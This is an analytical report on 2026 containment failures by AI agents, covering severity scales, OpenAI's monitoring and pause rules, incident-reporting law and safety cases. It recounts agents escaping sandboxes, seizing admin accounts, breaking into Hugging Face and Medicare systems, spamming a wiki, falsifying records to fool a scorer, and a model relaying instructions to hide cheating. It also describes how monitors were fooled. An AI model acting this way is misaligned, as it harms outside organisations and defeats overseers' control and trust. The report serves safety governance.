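On METR's overreach axis, the agents clearly subverted routine security. The top tier requires evidence that they resisted an investigation or a shutdown, and there is little. OpenAI found in July that they had regained control of its package service, but they had done so to work on their tasks and apparently did not know that staff were after them. They score lower on deception because the ones that falsified records seem to have been trying to fool the scorer rather than people. METR's scale also has no obvious way to score a group. About 700 agents took part and a few refused, so a single score has to describe either the typical agent or the worst one.

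Gruetzemacher's scale gives a much milder result, because control was fairly easy to regain once someone noticed the loss. Regaining it took a lot of work, but nobody had to cut off a country's network. In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 package repositories they had used for messages. It had reported the whole family of research models as shut down by July 23, but found another saved version still in light use and shut that down on July 29.

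A low class of this kind can be misleading because it is based on the assumption that somebody has noticed the failure. Gruetzemacher explicitly leaves detection out of his framework. The agents would have been as easy to stop on July 11 as on July 20, but that doesn't help the victim until somebody orders a shutdown.

It is also unclear which kind of response the intrusion called for. The agents intentionally got round controls, which sounds adversarial, but they did so mainly to pass a test. Their coordination emerged from many separate runs, much as in Gruetzemacher's examples of accidents. He accepts that adversarial and accidental cases can overlap. In early July, OpenAI in effect chose the quick reset that suits an accident, and the agents were soon back on the internet. That outcome is a reason to prefer the slower response whenever agents have searched for a way round a control, even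 for trivial reasons.

The disagreement between "escalate" and "Deviation" is about timing. Apollo Research's scale counts harm that has already happened, which was small by national standards. Criterion 3 is meant to involve other people while the harm is still avoidable, so it will often cause escalations that look excessive afterwards. INES, the nuclear scale, resolves a similar conflict by using the highest rating an event receives. That rule would be sensible for deciding how urgently to act, but poor for telling the public how much damage there was.

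### Which alerts stop a run at OpenAI?

A severity grade is useful to the staff on duty only if they know what action it requires. In August 2026 OpenAI published rules that link grades to actions, at least for the most serious alerts. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring in several stages. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the agent's actions and any available reasoning.

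OpenAI effectively uses two grades. When monitors flag concerning activity of any kind, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. A likely violation of a critical security boundary triggers a page to the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If the teams can't conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

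Under the second rule, staff can stop a run without first showing that an event is dangerous, and uncertainty counts in favour of stopping. If both steps take the full time, about an hour passes between the monitors flagging a problem and the pause. That would probably have been fast enough in July, when agents took most of a day to spread from one of Hugging Face's machines to several clusters. It would be too slow for an attack like the 14-minute theft that Tewari described.

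The August rule might not have changed the decision of June 27, when staff let the test continue after an alarm. Staff had traced the alarm to agents that were exchanging messages and reaching other parts of the network, and apparently judged this tolerable. Under the August rule, a real alarm at the highest grade leads to a pause, even if staff think it unimportant. But the alarm has to get that grade first, and OpenAI has not defined a critical security boundary. If the monitors had graded the agents' movements inside the research network as merely "concerning", staff would have received a notification and could have made the same decision.

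OpenAI is developing a fuller set of severity levels to close this gap. It lists three kinds of behaviour that may require escalation: attempts to bypass a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and bypassing another company's security. Unauthorised coordination was plainly happening on June 27. For training, OpenAI also plans thresholds that separate problems requiring immediate containment from those it can correct during the run or before the next one. It also intends to specify who may order a pause and who may approve a restart, which nobody had settled clearly enough in early July.

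In August the monitoring rules applied to all reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, and to all tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. They also covered all other tool use by Astra, the model OpenAI was then preparing for release. A weaker model can therefore still run without this monitoring, even though agents of modest ability can find an access point that somebody has left unsecured.

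Monitors can also fail. A METR researcher who spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model disabled or fooled the company's existing monitors with modest effort. According to METR, the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes. This supports OpenAI's decision to monitor reasoning as well as actions, as long as models still reason in readable language.

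### A small crossing and a wide pause

On September 20, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on DNS, the system that translates web names into network addresses, and asked an outside chatbot a question. OpenAI stopped the run, according to the Press Trust of India. By September 25, the company had also said it would pause all other training, testing and use with tools, broadly defined, for its most capable models.

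As a crossing, this was much smaller than what OpenAI had tolerated in June:

| Date (2026) | What had happened | What OpenAI stopped |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | Agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network | Nothing |
| July 5 | Agents had become administrators of the service | The service, until its rebuild; tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 20 | Agents had broken into Hugging Face and an OpenAI cluster | ExploitGym, and research runs of frontier models that could execute code or use tools with possible internet access |
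| July 25 | The same events, after further investigation | All training and use of the research model and its derivatives |
| August | OpenAI was repairing its defences and had found signs that Astra might have critical hacking ability | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks |
| September 20–25 | One agent had got past a filter and queried a chatbot | The affected run, then all other work with tools on the most capable models |

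None of the severity scales would rank the September bypass above the June one. The September bypass might have scored a little for overreach on METR's axes, and its known harm was close to zero. The August rule explains only the first half of OpenAI's response, because it requires staff to pause the relevant activity but does not cover other runs.

The wide pause makes more sense as a judgement about the control than about the agent. OpenAI had spent the summer rebuilding its network isolation so that a single failure would not let an agent out. When an agent got out anyway, OpenAI had reason to doubt the isolation of every run that relied on the same kind of filter. On this view, the width of a pause should depend on how many runs share the failed control. A harmless crossing of a boundary used everywhere can justify a wider pause than a damaging crossing that depended on a single faulty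 machine.

By that standard, the June 27 incident would also have justified a fairly wide pause, because many runs shared the package service. OpenAI probably responded more strongly in September because it had just learned what a small crossing could lead to.

The September case is ambiguous evidence for this view, though, because the Associated Press linked the pause to a different event, the discovery that agents had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI may well have been responding to both.

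The companies also faced commercial pressure. In mid-August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic was saying it would not need to pause its most capable models if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed. By early September it had paused some training too. Fortune (2026) noted that both companies were reportedly preparing for trillion-dollar stock market flotations and seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety. A pause announced in these circumstances may be longer or wider than the incident alone would justify, though a company close to a flotation also has strong reasons to keep a pause short.

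### What METR wants companies to record and investigate

In July, METR called on AI companies to log incidents of agent misbehaviour systematically and to investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or closely reviewing each investigation. The Decoder reports that METR wants each investigation to cover the causes as well as the behaviour. Investigators would try to determine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the company's planned fixes would address the cause.

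Such a log should include severity as well as a count, because a steady total can hide a rise in serious incidents. After July, OpenAI reviewed the reasoning its agents had written during one of the training runs that produced the research model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as passing on data that other agents were not meant to have, had risen sharply during training.

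*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and information about the tools the agent used, so that investigators can request them later. It sorts causes into three types, and the July intrusion seems to have had all of them. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, which is a cause within the system. The impossible tasks and the shared package service were causes in its context. The agents' mistaken belief about how the scorer worked was what the framework calls a cognitive cause. An investigation that considered only one of these causes would probably recommend an incomplete repair.

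The outside investigation of the July intrusion was much narrower than the kind METR wants. Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI, and Redwood Research says their agreement with the company covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in the attack. OpenAI therefore remains the main source on the training that produced that behaviour.

METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, interview staff and search the training data for earlier signs. Ideally, they would also retrain a model without some of that data to see whether the behaviour disappears. This would be much better evidence of cause than a transcript, since an agent's stated reasons don't reveal how training produced them. It would also require the company to expose some of its most valuable secrets and, for a large model, to use a lot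 of computing power. METR accepts that a narrower first investigation can establish the basic facts sooner. A company that runs tens of thousands of agents can investigate only a few incidents this thoroughly, and the severity grade helps it choose which ones.

### What do false alarms cost?

Rules that favour stopping agents will sometimes stop harmless work. Suppose a developer runs 300,000 agents a month, and one of them crosses a critical boundary. The developer's monitor catches that agent but also raises the highest alarm for one harmless run in 10,000. Staff then receive about 30 false alarms for each real one.

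Even if an alarm has only a 3% chance of being real, a pause is worthwhile if it costs little enough. If p is the chance that the alarm is real, L is the loss that a pause would prevent, and C is the cost of pausing, the developer should pause when p × L is greater than C. If L is $10 million and pausing one run costs $10,000, the pause is worthwhile when p is above 0.1%. If the developer would instead pause every run, at a cost of $5 million, p has to exceed 50%.

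These figures are invented, but they illustrate why one alert should normally stop one run, and why a wide pause requires better evidence. OpenAI's 30-minute rule fits the single-run case. In September, OpenAI had confirmed the crossing but did not know how many other runs could do the same.

Gruetzemacher considers automatic circuit-breakers suitable for local shutdowns, which people can reverse quickly, but generally not for Class 2 measures. A false alarm that shut down power and water supplies would itself be a catastrophe, so he would require extremely confident verification and the highest political approval before anyone took Class 2 measures.

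Reducing false alarms without missing real failures also costs money. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. Staged monitoring limits the expense because the expensive investigators review only what the cheap detectors flag.

The effect on people is more worrying. Staff who have dismissed 30 alarms in a row will probably examine the next one less carefully, and may in practice accept less than "conclusive" proof that it is false. Managers who lose a day's work to each pause may ask for less sensitive monitors. An operator can limit both effects by paging staff only when a serious boundary is crossed and by watching smaller crossings for changes in rate or severity. Gomez and colleagues recommend a similar approach for harms that never stop entirely, modelled on banks, which expect some fraud and escalate when losses exceed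 a set tolerance. For the message board at OpenAI, such an alarm would have had to track severity, because the total number of unauthorised messages barely changed.

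## Which partial failures must be reported by law?

Developers can change the severity grades they set themselves, but not the legal definitions of a reportable incident. A company that fails to report an incident that meets one of these definitions may have to pay a penalty. Most of the definitions in California, New York and EU law are based on injury or serious damage. A partial containment failure often causes neither, so the law may not require a developer to report one, even when its core safety boundary has failed.

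### Four definitions

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, whether or not the developer has released them. Developers must report every "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI legislation, recognises four kinds:

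- **Weight theft or tampering:** someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- **Catastrophic harm:** harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- **Loss of control:** the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception:** a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

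A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of conduct: giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of the developer or user. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, a fall in share value doesn't count as property damage. The Hugging Face intrusion met the conduct requirement because it was a cyberattack that no human directed, but its known damage was far below these thresholds.

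The phrase "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" does not make it entirely clear how much harm has to occur. It could mean harm above the thresholds, or any harm from an event that might have exceeded them. The first reading seems more natural, because a risk of more than 50 deaths has hardly materialised if only one person is hurt.

If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, the theft alone would not be a critical safety incident. Gomez and colleagues describe the rule on weight theft as also covering property damage, but the definition that governs reporting mentions only death and bodily injury. They also point out that a developer can see that someone has taken the weights but usually can't see what the thief does with them. The developer may therefore never learn that the theft caused harm and must be reported.

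New York's RAISE Act shows how much the duty to report depends on a law's wording. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered the theft or escape of weights, unauthorised use of a model, critical failures of technical or administrative controls, and models acting autonomously without a user's request. Such an event was reportable even if nobody was hurt, provided it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Under that wording, OpenAI would have found it hard to argue that its July failure was not reportable. Under an agreement with the governor, the legislature then amended the act and largely adopted California's definitions, including the injury requirement, but kept a shorter deadline of 72 hours. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

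Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report such incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay".

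An infringement of fundamental rights need not involve physical harm, so this part of the definition could cover some containment failures, such as a leak of private data. Gomez and colleagues doubt that developers can apply it in practice. A developer would first have to work out which obligations are relevant, what would infringe each one, and how an infringement would show up in its data.

Developers can follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code sets a reporting deadline for each type of incident. One type is a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes cyberattacks and the exfiltration of weights by a thief or by the model itself.

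| | Does it require injury? | Does weight theft count without further harm? | Does deceiving the developer count? | When is the report due? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Yes for weight theft and loss of control; huge property damage can also qualify as catastrophic harm | No | Yes, if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
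| RAISE Act as amended (New York) | Largely as in SB 53 | No | Largely as in SB 53 | 72 hours |
| AI Act, Article 3(49) (EU) | No, but one of the four listed results must occur | No | Not by itself | Without undue delay |
| Code of Practice (EU) | No | Yes, as a serious cybersecurity breach | Not by itself | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

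The Code comes closest to treating the loss of a boundary as reportable in itself. But it applies only to "serious" breaches, and a company that has had a breach has an incentive to decide that it was minor.

### When does deceiving the developer count?

According to Gomez and colleagues, California's rule on deception is the only reporting trigger in SB 53 or the AI Act that clearly applies before anyone has confirmed harm. The rule might therefore cover a contained failure in which a model tried to mislead the people overseeing it.

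OpenAI has since described a possible candidate. According to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, an unreleased model in training passed on unauthorised instructions telling an agent to ignore OpenAI's instructions and conceal cases in which it had cheated. If the agent followed them, it would have been hiding its conduct from its developer. CNA's account does not suggest that OpenAI set up the training to provoke this, so the exception for tests probably would not apply.

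But the behaviour must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. An agent that hides a botched spreadsheet is deceptive, but the deception may pose no catastrophic risk. If it hides its cheating, that may reveal a general willingness to evade oversight, which would matter much more in a model that can break into other companies' systems. The law gives no method for deciding between these interpretations, and the developer makes the first judgement.

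In the July intrusion, OpenAI's agents falsified some of their records, but apparently to fool the automated scorer rather than staff. The scorer could count as part of the developer's "controls or monitoring", because it belongs to the developer and checks the agent's work. But fooling it could also be seen as ordinary cheating on a test. A regulator would probably have to decide.

### Incidents and hazards

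The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, distinguishes between AI incidents and AI hazards, which suits partial failures better. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The recognised harms resemble the AI Act's four results, but they don't have to be "serious". An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

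In the earlier example of the office assistant, the email containing a salary file was only a hazard, because the filter blocked it. If it had reached the outside accountant, it would have been an incident, because it would have violated someone's privacy. The distinction is similar to that between a near miss and harm, although a hazard can also be a standing weakness that nothing has yet exploited.

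*AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security*, an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, covers the escapes reported in August, in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot got out of test environments and carried out unauthorised activity online. The entry classes these events together as an incident, on the grounds that the intrusions harmed property and organisations' security. The reasoning is AI-generated and unofficial, as it is in the monitor's entry on Anthropic's tests.

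The classification is reasonable for the attack on Hugging Face, whose staff had to repair damage. But the entry's reasoning also treats unauthorised access and attempts to cause harm as sufficient, even where defenders contained the attack without any damage. Under the OECD's definitions, a failed attempt seems closer to a hazard. The entry may have reached the right classification by grouping together cases that should have been classified differently from each other.

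Neither label obliges a company to report anything. Gomez and colleagues write that the OECD found laws and databases differ significantly on whether a near miss counts as an incident and whether actual harm must occur. Two of OpenAI's other incidents illustrate this.

### The German wiki

In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over DSEwiki, a German website for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts there. The researchers, led by the Nightingale Collective, reconstructed the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published their findings on September 4.

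OpenAI already knew about the episode and acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed it. The company said the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had reported before, according to CNA. It also conceded that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such behaviour, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

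The company's legal position seems sound. Nobody has reported an injury, a theft of model weights or an attempt to deceive OpenAI, so the episode would not be a critical safety incident under SB 53 or the amended RAISE Act. Spamming a wiki would hardly count as serious harm to property under the AI Act. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, comes closest to covering the episode, but The Next Web argues that it doesn't fit neatly into the Code's categories of security breach or serious harm. "Cybersecurity breach" is an awkward description because people can normally edit a wiki without breaking into it.

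Under this reference's definitions, the event was at least a crossing, because the agents wrote to an outsider's site without permission. It was also a breach if OpenAI's case for running the agents depended on keeping them off the open internet. An event can therefore be a breach of containment without being a reportable incident under any of the four definitions.

### OpenAI's disclosure framework

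On September 16, eleven days after its acknowledgement, OpenAI published the promised framework, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. The framework is voluntary and sets out how the company will track, investigate and disclose cases of misalignment. Any employee can flag a possible case to the safety and alignment teams, who assess what happened, what remains unknown, whether anyone outside the company was affected and whether to disclose it.

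Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks:

| Track | Cases it covers | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | OpenAI can report the case with limited further investigation | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | The case needs more technical review | 12 business days |
| Large investigation | The case is complex and may require notifying third parties or a broader safety review | None |

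The tracks depend on how much work remains before publication, not on how serious the event was. Serious events often need more work because they take longer to understand, so the cases the public has most reason to hear about have no deadline. Legal rules generally set shorter deadlines for more serious events. California shortens its deadline to 24 hours when lives are at risk, and the EU's Code allows only two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

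According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), OpenAI says the Hugging Face intrusion would have gone on the Large Investigation track. OpenAI disclosed its role in that attack the day after making the connection, so the track doesn't stop it from publishing early. But Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion, which gave OpenAI a strong reason to hurry. OpenAI would not have that reason in a case that nobody outside the company had noticed.

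OpenAI's procedures would now at least cover the wiki episode. It might go on the same open-ended track because it involved a third party, and the investigators could still decide against publication. OpenAI's record gives some reason to worry about this discretion. CNA notes that the company has acknowledged some incidents, including an intrusion into the software repository RubyGems, only after outsiders reported them publicly.

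The initial reports also show how late a disclosure can come. OpenAI described them as covering the previous six months, but one case dates from October 2025. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, the model in that case was being tested on its ability to cite public data. When it couldn't find the information it needed, it uploaded a file to a temporary hosting service and tried to cite that file as a source. In April 2026, an agent working with others on a task restricted to local files uploaded some of the files to the public internet to share them.

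As OpenAI warns, these reports can't show how often such incidents happen. It calls them an initial set that doesn't reflect the full range or severity of cases. According to the Indian Express, OpenAI wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators, and is working on ways to report incidents to the US government.

### The Medicare files

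On June 18, 2026, an agent running on an unreleased OpenAI model opened non-public statistics belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the agent was searching for answers during an evaluation, and that agents also breached other Australian government websites that month. According to OpenAI, the agents accessed no personal health records or sensitive data.

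OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August, while reviewing earlier activity after the Hugging Face attack. It told the Australian government by emailing a publicly available address on September 10, 84 days after the intrusion and 10 to 40 days after discovering it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts show delays and worries in Canberra.

SB 53 would not have required a report of this case either, because nobody was hurt and there is no public evidence that the agent tried to deceive OpenAI. The AI Act's definition probably doesn't cover it, because looking at unpublished statistics is not serious harm to property.

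The Code of Practice fits this case more closely. An agent entering a government system without permission could reasonably count as a cyberattack, and the government concerned would probably call it serious. If so, and if the EU rules apply, OpenAI would have had five days to report it after becoming aware of its model's involvement. Even if it learned of this as late as August 31, the deadline would have passed on September 5. It is uncertain whether the EU rules apply, because their duties for general-purpose models mainly concern models on the European market, and this one was unreleased.

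| Definition | German wiki | Medicare files |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| RAISE Act as amended | Not reportable, even if it had been in force | Not reportable, even if it had been in force |
| AI Act, Article 3(49) | Not a serious incident | Probably not a serious incident |
| Code of Practice | Doubtful | Arguably a serious cybersecurity breach, if the model is covered |
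| OECD | Hazard, or incident if a spammed site counts as harmed property | Incident, on the reasoning in the monitor's August entry |

These results show how little the four sets of rules cover, but stricter reporting thresholds alone would not have solved the problem in Australia. A report under the Code would have gone to Brussels, and a report under SB 53 to California. Neither requires the developer to tell the organisation whose system its agent entered. California also exempts incident reports from its public records law, so the public might have seen only an anonymised entry in an annual summary. Privacy laws can require a company to notify the people affected, but usually only when personal data is involved.

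A developer may therefore have to inform a regulator, the victim and the public separately. OpenAI's framework mainly covers disclosure to the public, while the legal definitions cover reports to regulators. In the Medicare case, the victim needed the information first, so that it could fix the security hole and check whether anyone else had used it.

OpenAI has accepted much of this criticism. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on October 6. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports the company's admission that its initial responses "fell short". Kwon said OpenAI had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", and now notifies affected parties immediately. He also said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches.

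### From legal terms to internal triage

A legal definition has an effect only if someone at the company checks events against it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its obligations under SB 53 and the EU's Code. For incidents, the company relies on an internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which uses broader definitions than the laws do. This is meant to let it collect many possible incidents and then work out which ones the law covers.

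The process has four main steps:

1. **Detection.** A possible incident can come from automated monitoring, an employee, a user's complaint, a regulator, the press, or a review of activity on or off OpenAI's services.
2. **Triage.** Staff decide whether it qualifies as an AI safety incident, determine its severity and notify the appropriate teams.
3. **Investigation and response.** Response teams contain the incident where necessary and establish its root cause, scope and impact.
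4. **External reporting.** OpenAI analyses whether any law requires a report and whether it should contact anyone voluntarily. If a report is due, staff assemble it from what the investigation and repairs have revealed.

Starting with broad definitions is sensible because staff responding to an alarm can act without first interpreting a statute, and events below the legal thresholds still get some attention. But the framework's severity levels aren't public, so outsiders can't tell which events would reach the people who do the legal analysis.

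A developer that investigates root cause and impact before starting the legal analysis could also miss a reporting deadline. The investigation may fit within California's 15 days, but it would be difficult to complete in New York's 72 hours, so staff will have to start the legal analysis while they still know little. SB 53 makes this easier by allowing a developer to file an amended report when it learns more.

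A containment failure may also fall under two response plans at once. OpenAI has a separate Cybersecurity Incident Response Plan for some reportable events, and an agent that breaks into another company is both a security incident and a case of a model exceeding its authority. If each team expects the other to report it, the incident could go unreported, much as the people who restarted OpenAI's tests in July missed what colleagues had learned in June.

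Unreleased models may be another gap. The framework's risk assessments cover models OpenAI has deployed externally, but cover internal ones only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and the one that opened the Medicare files, ran on unreleased models. California's reporting duty has no exception for them, and the state's reporting form must include a question about whether an incident involved internal use, so OpenAI has to include unreleased models in its triage.

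Legal triage determines only whether OpenAI must report an event. In the wiki case, OpenAI apparently stayed silent because there had been no security incident. The September framework adds the separate question of whether the public should know anyway, but OpenAI decides the answer.

### Should near misses be reportable?

There are reasonable arguments for requiring reports only after harm. A company can usually tell whether someone has died, whereas almost any failure could have caused harm under some circumstances. Developers now run so many agents that a duty to report every crossing could overwhelm a state office with trivial cases. The reports would also describe weaknesses that the developer may not have fixed, and an attacker who obtained the reports could exploit them.

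A wider reporting duty could also discourage companies from looking for failures. Anthropic found its fourth intrusion by reviewing old test records. A company that expects a fine for each discovery might search less thoroughly. Aviation deals with this problem by investigating near misses under a no-blame principle, as Gomez and colleagues point out. A similar approach could work for AI if the law penalised concealment instead of the reported failure.

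The case for reporting near misses is stronger for the most serious failures, because a report made after someone has been injured is mostly useful as a record of what happened. Gomez and colleagues would require escalation before harm when three conditions hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and its consequences. A theft of a dangerous model's weights could easily meet all three.

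Early reports also help other companies. OpenAI learned of the intrusion from Irregular's test environment because the contractor passed on a warning. A reporting duty would make such warnings less dependent on goodwill if the regulator shared them with companies using the same environment.

Lawmakers can require firms to report some incidents short of catastrophe without requiring them to report everything. EU rules for financial firms do this with thresholds such as 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption or €100,000 in losses. Gomez and colleagues favour graduated thresholds of this kind because firms can measure them. They warn that California's very high thresholds would miss incidents such as a cyber breach that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 users.

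A workable rule could require a report when weights leave the developer's control, when an agent enters or alters an outsider's system without permission, or when a boundary fails that the developer relied on to justify running the system. None of these triggers would require proof of injury or of what the agent knew. The developer would notify any affected outsider immediately and the regulator within days, then correct the details later. Developers could report smaller boundary crossings in a periodic summary of their number and severity. California already has a suitable channel for this, because large developers must send the state a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

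This proposal's weak point is that developers would have to define their core safety boundary before anything went wrong and could choose one that rarely fails. The rule on outsiders' systems would limit the damage from such a choice, because developers don't control that line. It would also have covered the wiki and the Medicare files.

The rule might also have made a difference at OpenAI before July. In late May, staff noticed agents using the internet without permission. Reporting this to a regulator would have required someone to write down, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, how the agents had got out and what was stopping them from doing it again, although it would not have repaired the package service.

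## What does a containment failure do to a safety case?

A developer that writes down what stops its agents from escaping has begun to write a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from safety-critical industries, and the debate about applying it to advanced AI is still new. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. The paper counts training as part of development, and OpenAI's agents first got onto the internet during training, in May 2026.

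A containment failure removes part of the argument. Whether the conclusion survives depends on how the parts fit together.

### A small safety case

Suppose a company wants to measure how well an agent can hack, using practice targets inside a sandbox. All the figures in this example are invented. The top claim is that each run has less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of affecting any system outside the company. Three sub-claims support it:

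| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| **Isolation:** the sandbox stops 99 of every 100 attempts to get out | A check of every network route, and attacks on the sandbox by a capable model | The agent is no better at hacking than the model that attacked the sandbox |
| **Monitoring:** staff receive an alert for 95% of escapes | Staged escapes, with a count of the alerts | The agent can't alter the logs |
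| **Response:** after 95% of alerts, staff stop the run before it affects an outsider | Drills at different times of day | An escaped agent needs more than 30 minutes to affect anyone |

The company also estimates that the agent tries to get out in 1 of every 50 runs. Staff can stop an escape only if monitoring and response both work, which happens in about nine cases in ten (0.95 × 0.95). If the failures are independent, the chance that a run affects an outsider is 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00002, or 1 in 50,000. The top claim allows a chance 25 times as high.

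The next table shows what happens when one part fails completely.

| What fails | Chance per run of affecting an outsider | Effect on the top claim |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | About 1 in 50,000 | It holds |
| Monitoring or response | About 1 in 5,000 | It survives with a much smaller margin |
| Isolation | About 1 in 500 | It falls |
| Isolation, but the company now allows only routine coding, in which the agent tries to get out in 1 of every 500 runs | About 1 in 5,000 | A narrower claim holds |

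OpenAI narrowed its claims in roughly this way after July. It paused its riskier research runs, built a more restricted way to run code, and assessed each workload before letting it resume. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that by mid-August some training and tests of Astra met the new standards, while a significant number of other workloads remained paused. OpenAI could then argue that particular workloads were safe in the rebuilt part of its research environment, but no longer that the environment was safe for frontier models in general.

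A false assumption can weaken a safety case more than a failed control can. If an agent can do harm in 14 minutes, the response drills are irrelevant, however well staff performed in them. If the agent is a much better hacker than the model that attacked the sandbox, the figure of 99 in 100 doesn't apply to it, and the agent may also be able to reach the logs.

A failure can also invalidate the evidence for a sub-claim without showing that the sub-claim is false. The DNS bypass at OpenAI in September did this to evidence about the company's other training runs. The argument then fails even though the system may be safe, and the developer should pause until it has new evidence.

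### A more exact meaning for "core safety boundary"

A boundary is core to a claim if the rest of the safety case would not support the claim on its own. In the example, the sandbox wall is core to the claim about hacking tests, because without it the risk rises to four times the permitted level. It isn't core to the claim about routine coding, which holds without the wall.

Whether a boundary is core also depends on how much risk the developer has said it will accept. If the company had promised a risk below 1 in 10,000, losing the monitors would have invalidated the claim too.

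Some cases have no single core boundary. If a company has two independent boundaries and either would be enough, losing one is a contained failure and losing both is a breach. Accident analysts call the two failures together a minimal cut set, meaning the smallest combination of failures that can cause the accident. Once one boundary fails, the other becomes core, so the company has to revise its safety case even if nobody was harmed.

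The definition can't prevent a company from choosing a claim so weak that no failure breaks it, or from making up favourable figures. But it does require the company to commit itself in writing before the failure, when a reviewer can still object that a 1 in 2,000 risk of hacking a stranger is unacceptable. After a failure, the question of breach is then the fairly narrow one of whether the event removed something the written argument needs.

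### The weakest-link rule

Real developers rarely have reliable figures for any of this. Singh and colleagues propose a rule that works with grades instead. They grade the evidence from a test environment as absent, weak, moderate or strong on 15 dimensions, including containment, timing and observability, which is how much of what happened the records capture. For any claim, a reviewer picks out the dimensions whose failure would by itself invalidate the argument. The claim can't have a higher grade than the lowest of these:

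L(D) = min e(d), over every d in Rel(D)

Here D is the claim about deployment, Rel(D) is the set of necessary dimensions, e(d) is the grade of the evidence on dimension d, and L(D) is the highest grade the claim may have. Public evidence on a necessary dimension counts as absent if it is too unclear to grade.

One of their worked examples is an agent that does well on simulated websites and tools. The records are complete and other people can repeat the test, so observability and reproducibility are strong. But the test provides no evidence that permission controls would contain the agent if it had real accounts, so the claim that it is safe to use with them gets the grade "absent". Running ten times as many simulated tasks would not raise that grade. The developer may claim only that the agent completes tasks with the limited powers it had in the sandbox.

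Under this rule, a containment failure lowers the grade for containment. If the claim depends on containment, its grade can't be higher than that new grade, however good the rest of the evidence is. Otherwise, its grade doesn't change. This is the same distinction as between a core boundary and any other boundary, but without the invented probabilities.

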